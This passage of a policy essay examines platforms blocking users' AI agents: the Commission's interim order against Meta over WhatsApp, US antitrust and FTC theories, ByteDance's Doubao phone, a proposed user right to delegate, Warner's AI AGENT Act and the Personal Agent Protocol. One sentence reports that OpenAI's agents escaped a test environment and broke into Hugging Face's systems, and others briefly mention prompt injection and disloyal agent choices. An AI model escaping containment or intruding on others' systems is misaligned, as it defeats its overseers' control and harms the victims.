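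The Italian authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into the app. On 24 December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy, three weeks before they would have removed the existing assistants. It found that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position through the ban, which could cause irreparable harm while the investigation continued.

The Commission opened its own case in December. On 4 March 2026 Meta readmitted rivals across Europe for a fee. Teresa Ribera (2026), who heads EU competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain and that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes.

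On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before October, including free access to WhatsApp, within five working days. Meta can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Italy had closed its own investigation on 8 June because the Commission had extended its investigation to cover Italy, according to Armellini's *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (2026).

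Meta called the EU's order to restore rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that European businesses pay for (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, since serving a popular assistant costs Meta money. A fee based on that cost would be fairer to both sides than free access or an unaffordable fee. But the Commission would have needed time to calculate it, and restoring the old terms was quicker.

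According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full text of the decision shows that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressure justified the exclusion, that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. A regulator that can demand a company's internal data can test a claim about technical pressure much better than a blocked user can.

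The law firm Slaughter and May, which advises Meta, says Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026. The appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order. Meta has a helpful precedent. In 2001 the court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health, and the Commission later withdrew that order. The Commission still has to prove its main case to a higher standard.

### Who else could use the WhatsApp ruling

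The WhatsApp order would not help most blocked agents. It protects assistants that users message through the business API, but gives no rights to an agent that opens a user's own WhatsApp account and reads her chats.

EU competition law applies only to dominant companies, and it treats withdrawing access more strictly than never granting it. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that a first refusal is generally abusive only if rivals cannot compete without access. Meta had let competing assistants onto WhatsApp and then removed them, so the Commission could act without proving this. Amazon, by contrast, never gave Muse access to its shop, and a shopping agent can compete without Amazon, though it would be less useful.

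The threshold may also be lower for a system that a company built for others to use. Google had refused to let an Italian app for finding charging points run on Android Auto, its system for car screens. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could survive without access. Google could still justify refusing if access would endanger security or be technically impossible. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argued that this reasoning covers WhatsApp's API, because Meta clearly built it for other companies. Steptoe nevertheless expects the main case to depend on whether assistants need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive.

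This distinction might lead a cautious platform never to encourage integration. A company that opens an interface to outside agents takes on a legal risk if it later closes the interface, while one that has always excluded them is safer. Hogan Lovells warns platforms against encouraging integration and then excluding outsiders after launching their own AI service.

Slow enforcement is another limit. The Commission's order came almost eight months after Meta changed its terms, which was fast compared with the Commission's usual antitrust investigations. Those take almost four years on average, according to a study for the Commission cited in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. The order against Meta was the second of its kind under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. A small agent provider could run out of money long before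 an ordinary case ended.

### The US rule on helping rivals

A blocked agent provider has weaker grounds for a claim under US antitrust law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a New York law firm that bought phone service from AT&T sued Verizon, which owned the local network. The firm alleged that Verizon was filling rivals' orders badly to keep customers for itself. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim because even a monopolist generally has no duty to aid its competitors.

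The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had for years sold a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. The court held the company liable because it had given up profitable sales, apparently to hurt a smaller competitor.

An agent provider could argue that its case resembles *Aspen*, because a shop that blocks an agent also turns away customers who would pay full price. But the provider would have to show that the shop has monopoly power, and most shops don't. Amazon could defend itself even if it had monopoly power, because it never had a voluntary arrangement with Muse and can say that it wants to protect its customers and advertising income. Pattison and colleagues expect platforms to rely on *Trinko* and don't consider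 ordinary antitrust law a promising route.

They think a legal challenge is more likely to succeed when a platform redesigns its product only to exclude others. In a 1998 case, a court upheld C.R. Bard's liability for altering its biopsy gun so that competitors' needles no longer fitted, because there was evidence that the change had no other purpose. A shop that rearranged its pages to confuse outside agents, with no benefit to shoppers, would be in a similar position. It would probably describe the change as a security measure, so a court would again have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

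### Covert blocking as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. It must show that a company's statement or omission would mislead a reasonable consumer and was likely to affect her decisions. Pattison and colleagues argue that secretly blocking or slowing agents could meet this standard. If a subscription service sells "full access" but quietly slows its subscribers' agents, someone who subscribed to use an agent might have chosen differently had she known.

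The theory is plausible but untested, and it depends on agents becoming important to ordinary customers. It also applies only to covert blocking. Williams-Sonoma emailed its ban to customers, so it deceived nobody. A company that secretly slows agents could avoid the problem by adding a sentence to its terms disclosing the practice. That would meet the checks on published rules and perhaps notice, but the ban would remain.

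The traveller would find it harder to challenge a traffic filter, because Cloudflare has usually promised her nothing. The airline might have misled her if it advertised that its site works with agents.

Section 5 of the FTC Act also forbids unfair practices, even when a company discloses them. To challenge a ban on AI agents as unfair, the FTC would have to show that it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the ban's benefits do not outweigh. Customers can usually avoid the harm of an announced ban by shopping elsewhere or without an agent. Bank customers have more trouble switching, but banks also have the strongest security argument for a ban.

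Consumers cannot sue under section 5, so they would have to persuade the FTC to act. State laws may give them or the agent providers a more direct route. FBT Gibbons points to California and Massachusetts, whose laws on unfair business practices might cover platform terms that suppress truthful comparisons. In *Epic v. Apple*, courts used California's law against Apple's rules on telling customers about other ways to pay. A term that stops an agent from showing a lower price elsewhere would resemble those rules more than a plain ban on automated purchases would.

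### ByteDance's Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao agent on a phone made by ZTE. A permission built into the phone's operating system let the agent read and tap the screen, so it could compare prices across shopping apps or send a message without help from the companies that ran those apps.

Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out or warned them of unusual activity. Others had trouble with Taobao and Alipay. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that the agent had probably triggered existing security checks. ByteDance turned off the agent's ability to operate WeChat. On 5 December it also restricted the agent's use in banking and payment apps, in some games, and for collecting rewards that apps give users for activity.

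ByteDance made these changes before any regulator had publicly ruled on the dispute. China's law against unfair competition would have given each side an argument. ByteDance could have cited the law's ban on maliciously making a service incompatible with a competitor's lawful product. Since October 2025 the law has also forbidden companies from taking another company's data by getting around technical protections, which would have helped Tencent if ByteDance's agent had collected data that way.

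In 2016 a Beijing court ruled for the social network Weibo against Maimai, a professional networking app, in a dispute over user data. It held that an outside app needs permission from both the user and the platform. Amazon made much the same argument against Perplexity.

Chinese regulators can force platforms to open up. In September 2021 the industry ministry told Tencent, Alibaba and other companies to stop blocking links to each other's services. Tencent and Alibaba now have AI assistants that compete with Doubao, so their security checks also protected their own products. Because ByteDance gave way so quickly, nobody outside the companies had to determine whether the checks were meant to stop fraud or a rival.

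## The case for a user's right to send an agent

Most laws that could force a platform to admit an agent protect the agent's provider as a competitor and benefit the user only indirectly. Pattison and colleagues start from the user instead, arguing that someone who may use a service herself should normally be able to send an agent, and that the platform should need a good reason to refuse it.

A user's right to send an agent is a bigger claim than the one Perplexity won on. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in that case, objected to a reading of computer-crime law that would give companies "veto power" over how people use public web pages. Rejecting that reading did not require Amazon to let the agent in.

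The six authors work in philosophy, law and computer science. One of them, Boulos, works for Imbue, an AI agent company that would benefit from the right they propose.

### Three principles

The authors call their first principle delegation. Their argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A user is entitled to a service, such as a newspaper she subscribes to.
2. Anyone who acts for her, with her authority, exercises her entitlement and doesn't need a separate one.
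3. An agent that keeps to the task she set acts for her in this way.
4. There should therefore be a strong presumption against blocking her agent.

They support the second step with an example from medical ethics. A surrogate who decides for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority, so a hospital that ignores the surrogate ignores the patient. The comparison is weaker for shopping. An unconscious patient has no other way to decide, while a customer whose agent is blocked can still buy the batteries herself, though she loses time and convenience. A blind customer who can't use the site without an agent is much closer to the patient's position.

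Platforms may forbid customers to lend their passwords to friends, so arguably they may also forbid lending them to agents. Pattison and colleagues respond that a friend gets something he might otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent would never have bought a newspaper subscription. That is true of the agent, but its provider can still profit from the visit, for example by learning what the user reads.

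The argument from delegation depends mainly on what the user was entitled to do in the first place. If Amazon's terms allow her to shop only in person, she has no right to shop by agent and therefore none to delegate. Pattison and colleagues reply that an agent is a tool like a browser, and that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor chooses. But this is a claim about what platforms should be allowed to put in their terms, and the argument from delegation can't establish it alone.

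Boulos offered a separate reason in his 2025 essay. He argued that companies that run the spaces where people live and work hold power much like a government's. He also argued that antitrust law corrects only abuses of monopoly, while refusing access is an industry-wide practice. If every shop bans agents, a customer can't avoid the ban by going elsewhere. Shoppers currently have some choice, because Walmart and Shopify admit Muse while Amazon doesn't.

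The principle of transparency applies to both platforms and agents. Platforms would disclose which agents they admit and block, and why, so that users could switch to another platform. Agents would identify themselves and the people they act for, so that platforms could distinguish them from scrapers.

Under the third principle, a platform could restrict agents only in proportion to concrete harm. Acceptable grounds include server load, fraud, other people's privacy, dangerous purchases such as controlled drugs, and anything that would be illegal if the user did it herself.

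### Five hard cases

Suppose four flatmates use one agent, connected to one flatmate's $10 newspaper subscription. The newspaper sees a single visitor with a valid login, but three people are reading without paying. The delegation principle rightly excludes those three, because the subscriber can delegate only her own reading. But the publisher would have trouble noticing them, because a credential that names the subscriber doesn't show who asked for the article or who received the summary.

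In an online group for bereaved parents, a member might want an agent to summarise the posts she missed. She is entitled to read them, but the other parents wrote them for people and never agreed to have an agent read them. Pattison and colleagues would still want a concrete justification for keeping agents out. A volunteer moderator would struggle to provide one, having no incident records until something has gone wrong. A rule adopted by the members seems like enough justification, perhaps with an exception for someone who needs software to take part.

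An agent provider might also keep every page its agents open and train models on them. Pattison and colleagues consider this a clear breach of the agent's delegated scope. But the provider could get the user's consent through its own terms, perhaps in return for a discount, which would bring the copying within that scope. A better objection is that a subscription to read a site usually includes no right to copy it for training, so the user has no such right to pass on.

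A bank customer may move her own money, so under the principle her agent may too, by default. Mistakes cost more in banking, though. US rules generally protect customers from transfers they didn't authorise, but if they gave someone access to the account, that person's transfers aren't covered until they tell the bank to stop allowing them. It is unclear how this applies to software that misreads an instruction. Proportionality would support letting the agent read balances and prepare payments while the customer confirms each new payee. It would support a complete ban only if nothing milder worked.

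The principles of delegation and transparency conflict on pages that anyone may read anonymously. A person can look at a price list without giving her name, so her agent should be able to as well, yet transparency requires the agent to identify her. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the agent should by default show only that somebody has authorised it. This keeps her name private, but if the agent still has to name its provider, a shop can show that provider's agents different prices. The anonymous credentials that Rescorla and Barnes propose would avoid this problem, but the agent would still have to prove something that a human visitor doesn't.

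### Objections to the right

One objection is that platforms own their servers, and a business can usually choose whom it deals with. Pattison and colleagues reply that they want to change the law, so *Trinko* doesn't settle the matter. They add that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which change how a user receives a site without its owner's approval. This comparison only partly supports a right to send an agent, because people may use ad blockers but sites may also turn them away for it, and some do. Pattison and colleagues also argue that platforms that present themselves as open, neutral marketplaces shouldn't dictate how people reach them. This is a fair point against eBay, but not against Williams-Sonoma, which mostly sells its own goods.

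The reply on the cost of traffic is stronger. The principle of proportionality allows restrictions based on cost, so a platform could still cap heavy use or charge for it. Since either measure deals with the load, it doesn't need a ban.

The objection about lost advertising is harder to answer. Pattison and colleagues say the complaint "rings rather hollow" from large platforms, which have themselves kept readers away from publishers' sites. That may be true, but it doesn't address the losses of small publishers. Pattison and colleagues also expect agents to pay for content through licences or very small payments. Suppose a site earns $10 in advertising from every 1,000 visits, and 400 of those visits move to agents, which don't look at advertisements. Its advertising income falls to $6. If agents pay a fifth of a cent per page, they bring in 80 cents, and the site would have to charge one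 cent per page to recover its loss. It might get that price, but nobody yet knows how many sites would.

The framework doesn't clearly allow such a fee either. It permits restrictions based on cost, but a lost advertisement isn't a cost of serving the page, and under the framework protecting advertising revenue may be an illegitimate reason to block agents. Publishers would need to know whether they may charge for what the page is worth or only for what it costs to deliver.

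Companies that copy sites in bulk could try to pass off their crawlers as users' agents. Pattison and colleagues answer that sites could block any crawler that fails to identify itself and its user, and that a provider that secretly collects training data has exceeded what the user delegated to it. Both answers work only if a site can check. A Web Bot Auth signature can confirm the provider's name, but the site can't see what the provider does with a page afterwards. The right would therefore need audits or penalties behind it. But bans on agents don't stop scrapers that pose as people, so refusing the right wouldn't solve the problem.

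The authors respond to safety concerns by saying that they defend only agents that have verified credentials, stay within their delegated scope and owe their users loyalty. This assumes that such agents can be built reliably, which critics of autonomous agents doubt. The mistaken purchases in Visa's tests and the danger of prompt injection give those critics some support.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) adds that auditors can't yet get a reliable record of why an agent did something. If an agent picks a $190 coat over a similar one at $150, it may have guessed that its user cares about the brand, or its provider may earn a commission. Goodman warns that a plausible but mistaken guess may be hard to distinguish from disloyalty.

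These problems also affect the platforms' own agents, so they don't justify admitting Amazon's agent and refusing all others. They are a good reason to start with tasks that are easy to limit and undo, because an agent that compiles a list of watches for sale can do far less damage than one that moves savings.

The last objection concerns bargaining. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence, including a marketplace experiment by Anthropic, that weaker agents get worse deals when they negotiate with stronger ones. Suppose a buyer and her neighbour could each talk a car dealer down to $8,900 on their own. With a cheap agent the buyer pays $8,800, and with an expensive one her neighbour pays $8,500. Both save money, but the neighbour saves more. If the dealer also has a strong agent, the buyer with the cheap agent might pay $9,100, which is more than she would have paid by negotiating herself.

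The paper mentions possible remedies, such as a basic agent for everyone or credentials that match agents of similar ability. It concedes that the problem will be hard to solve, but argues that agents could reduce the much larger imbalance between platforms and their users. That is possible, but the paper doesn't measure either effect. A right to send an agent would also be worth less to people who can afford only a less capable one.

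### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released on 29 June, would write much of this argument into US law. It would cover consumer services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year, including shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services. Amazon would easily qualify. United carries roughly 15 million passengers a month, so its ban on booking agents would probably survive, unless its loyalty scheme members count as customers.

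Users of a covered platform could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post, interact with others and change account settings for them "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents and give competing agents access equivalent to its own agent's. It could charge for use above a reasonable threshold, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, which don't obviously include lost advertising revenue.

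The agent would owe its user duties that no contract could waive. It would have to follow her directions, act with reasonable care, keep records for her and avoid benefiting itself at her expense. It could not sell her data or use it for advertising. However, the draft defines user data as information linked to a person, so this duty might not stop a provider from training a model on ordinary product pages.

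Providers would have to register with the FTC. The draft counts a person who runs her own agent as a provider, so someone using OpenClaw on a laptop would have to register. The FTC could let providers vouch for their own compliance when they register, which would reduce the burden. It could also set special terms for sensitive settings such as finance.

A platform could refuse an agent if its provider hasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the customer has withdrawn her consent. It could also refuse an agent that fails its privacy and security standards, which it would have to file with the FTC for publication. If Amazon refused Muse on this last ground, the process would be:

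1. Amazon tells Meta why Muse failed the standards and reports the refusal to the FTC.
2. Meta gets time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, while Amazon may keep Muse out.
3. If Amazon still refuses, Meta can appeal to the FTC.
4. The FTC can order access if the refusal was arbitrary or the information Amazon submitted doesn't support it.

This would give blocked agents the reasons, appeal and outside review they mostly lack today. But the provider, not the user, would receive the notice and have the right to appeal. A user could file a complaint with the FTC, though the draft doesn't require the platform to tell her anything.

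Senator Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July. He was its only sponsor, and the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks the attack strengthens the case for the bill's security and registration rules, but also raises the question of how much compulsory access would help attackers get in. The firm notes that the bill doesn't settle who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions or follows hidden ones. The bill also doesn't deal with agents that operate the user's own browser, as Comet does. It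 requires platforms to give agents a separate means of access, and a platform that does so could presumably keep blocking agents from the interface people use.

Goodman compares the bill to the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, in which the US communications regulator made telephone monopolies let customers attach other companies' devices. The decision opened a market they had controlled. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Engineers could test in advance whether a telephone would damage the network, while an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and the pages it reads. Goodman also worries about the FTC's independence, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. A registry that decides which agents may enter every large platform would be tempting to control.

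### Access to bank accounts

Banks in the EU already have to admit software that their customers choose. The second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, covers apps that read account data and apps that start payments. Suppose a woman in Munich uses a budgeting app to pay her landlord €900:

1. The app's maker, which holds a licence from a financial regulator, identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate.
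2. The app sends the bank the amount and the landlord's account number.
3. The bank asks her to approve the payment, normally with two proofs of identity, and her approval is valid only for that amount and that payee.
4. The bank treats the order as it would one she had entered herself.

The bank can't insist on a contract with the app's maker. It may refuse access only if it has objective evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. If the customer didn't authorise a payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. It can then recover the money from the app's maker if the maker was at fault.

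Under the directive, a provider needs the customer's consent but not the bank's, and a public regulator vets the provider first. The directive also shows that delegated access can work on a large scale without giving every program access.

The model is harder to apply to agents that work alone. Users have to approve payments, with exceptions such as some small or recurring ones, so an agent often can't pay a bill while its user is asleep. British banks have a partial solution called variable recurring payments, in which a customer approves in advance a maximum amount per payment and per month. The largest banks must offer these for transfers between a customer's own accounts, but wider use has depended on commercial agreements.

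The refund rule also wouldn't help someone whose agent chose the wrong television, because she authorised the payment. A common interface is fairly easy to define for banks because they all handle balances, payees and transfers. Shops differ much more, with their own rules on sizes, discounts, substitutions and returns.

The United States has not got as far. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have made banks share account data for free with apps their customers authorise. The rule didn't require banks to accept payment orders from those apps. Banks sued, the bureau decided to reconsider the rule, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked its enforcement in October 2025. JPMorgan had meanwhile begun negotiating fees with the companies that collect such data.

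### The Personal Agent Protocol

Without waiting for Congress, companies have started to build a shared standard for how agents interact with businesses. Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, on 6 October 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the other companies developing it.

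A company that takes part publishes a file, poppy.json, at a fixed address on its website. The agent reads the file to find out how to sign in and whether it can use an API, the web pages or the company's own agent. For tasks that need an account, the user normally signs in on the company's page through OAuth and decides whether the agent may only view her account or also make changes. She or the company can cancel the agent's access later.

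The Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes a hotel that could let any agent search for rooms, show it reservations after the user signs in, and let it book only with her approval. This is an improvement on giving an agent her password, which lets it do anything she can. In October, however, users could choose only between read and write access, with finer limits left for later, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker.

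Walmart customers will be able to approve every purchase an AI agent makes or set a spending limit, and agents' orders will stay separate from customers' personal orders, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). eNCA's *Walmart welcomes AI agents as Anthropic launches its own* (2026) reports that Walmart compared the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

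| | AI AGENT Act draft | EU payment rules | Personal Agent Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who vets the provider | FTC or a certification body | Financial regulator | Each company |
| When a platform may refuse | On listed grounds, with an appeal | On evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access | Whenever it likes |
| What the user controls | Scope and cancellation | Which accounts an app reads, which payments it starts | Read or write access, and cancellation |
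| Who bears an unauthorised loss | Not settled | The bank first, then the provider if at fault | Left to the companies' terms |

Adoption has reportedly been quick. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean forum post, reports that version 1.0 was out by mid-November, with more than 100 design partners. According to Sierra, every Shopify shop publishes the file automatically, and Muse looks for it first on every site it visits. But the post also describes a check of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, in which all four files used version 0.4. An agent built only for version 1.0 can't read those files. Signed approvals and payments tied to them were still planned.

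Several standards may also compete. Dina's *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026) reports that Stripe and Shopify already support a rival protocol run by Visa. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in late November that rival AI companies were working on shared protocols for agents.

The protocol gives users a safer way to delegate to agents, but it doesn't give them a right to delegate. Each company decides which agents to allow and what they can do, and it doesn't have to show that refusing an agent prevents any harm. Amazon, for example, could adopt the whole protocol and still block every agent except its own.
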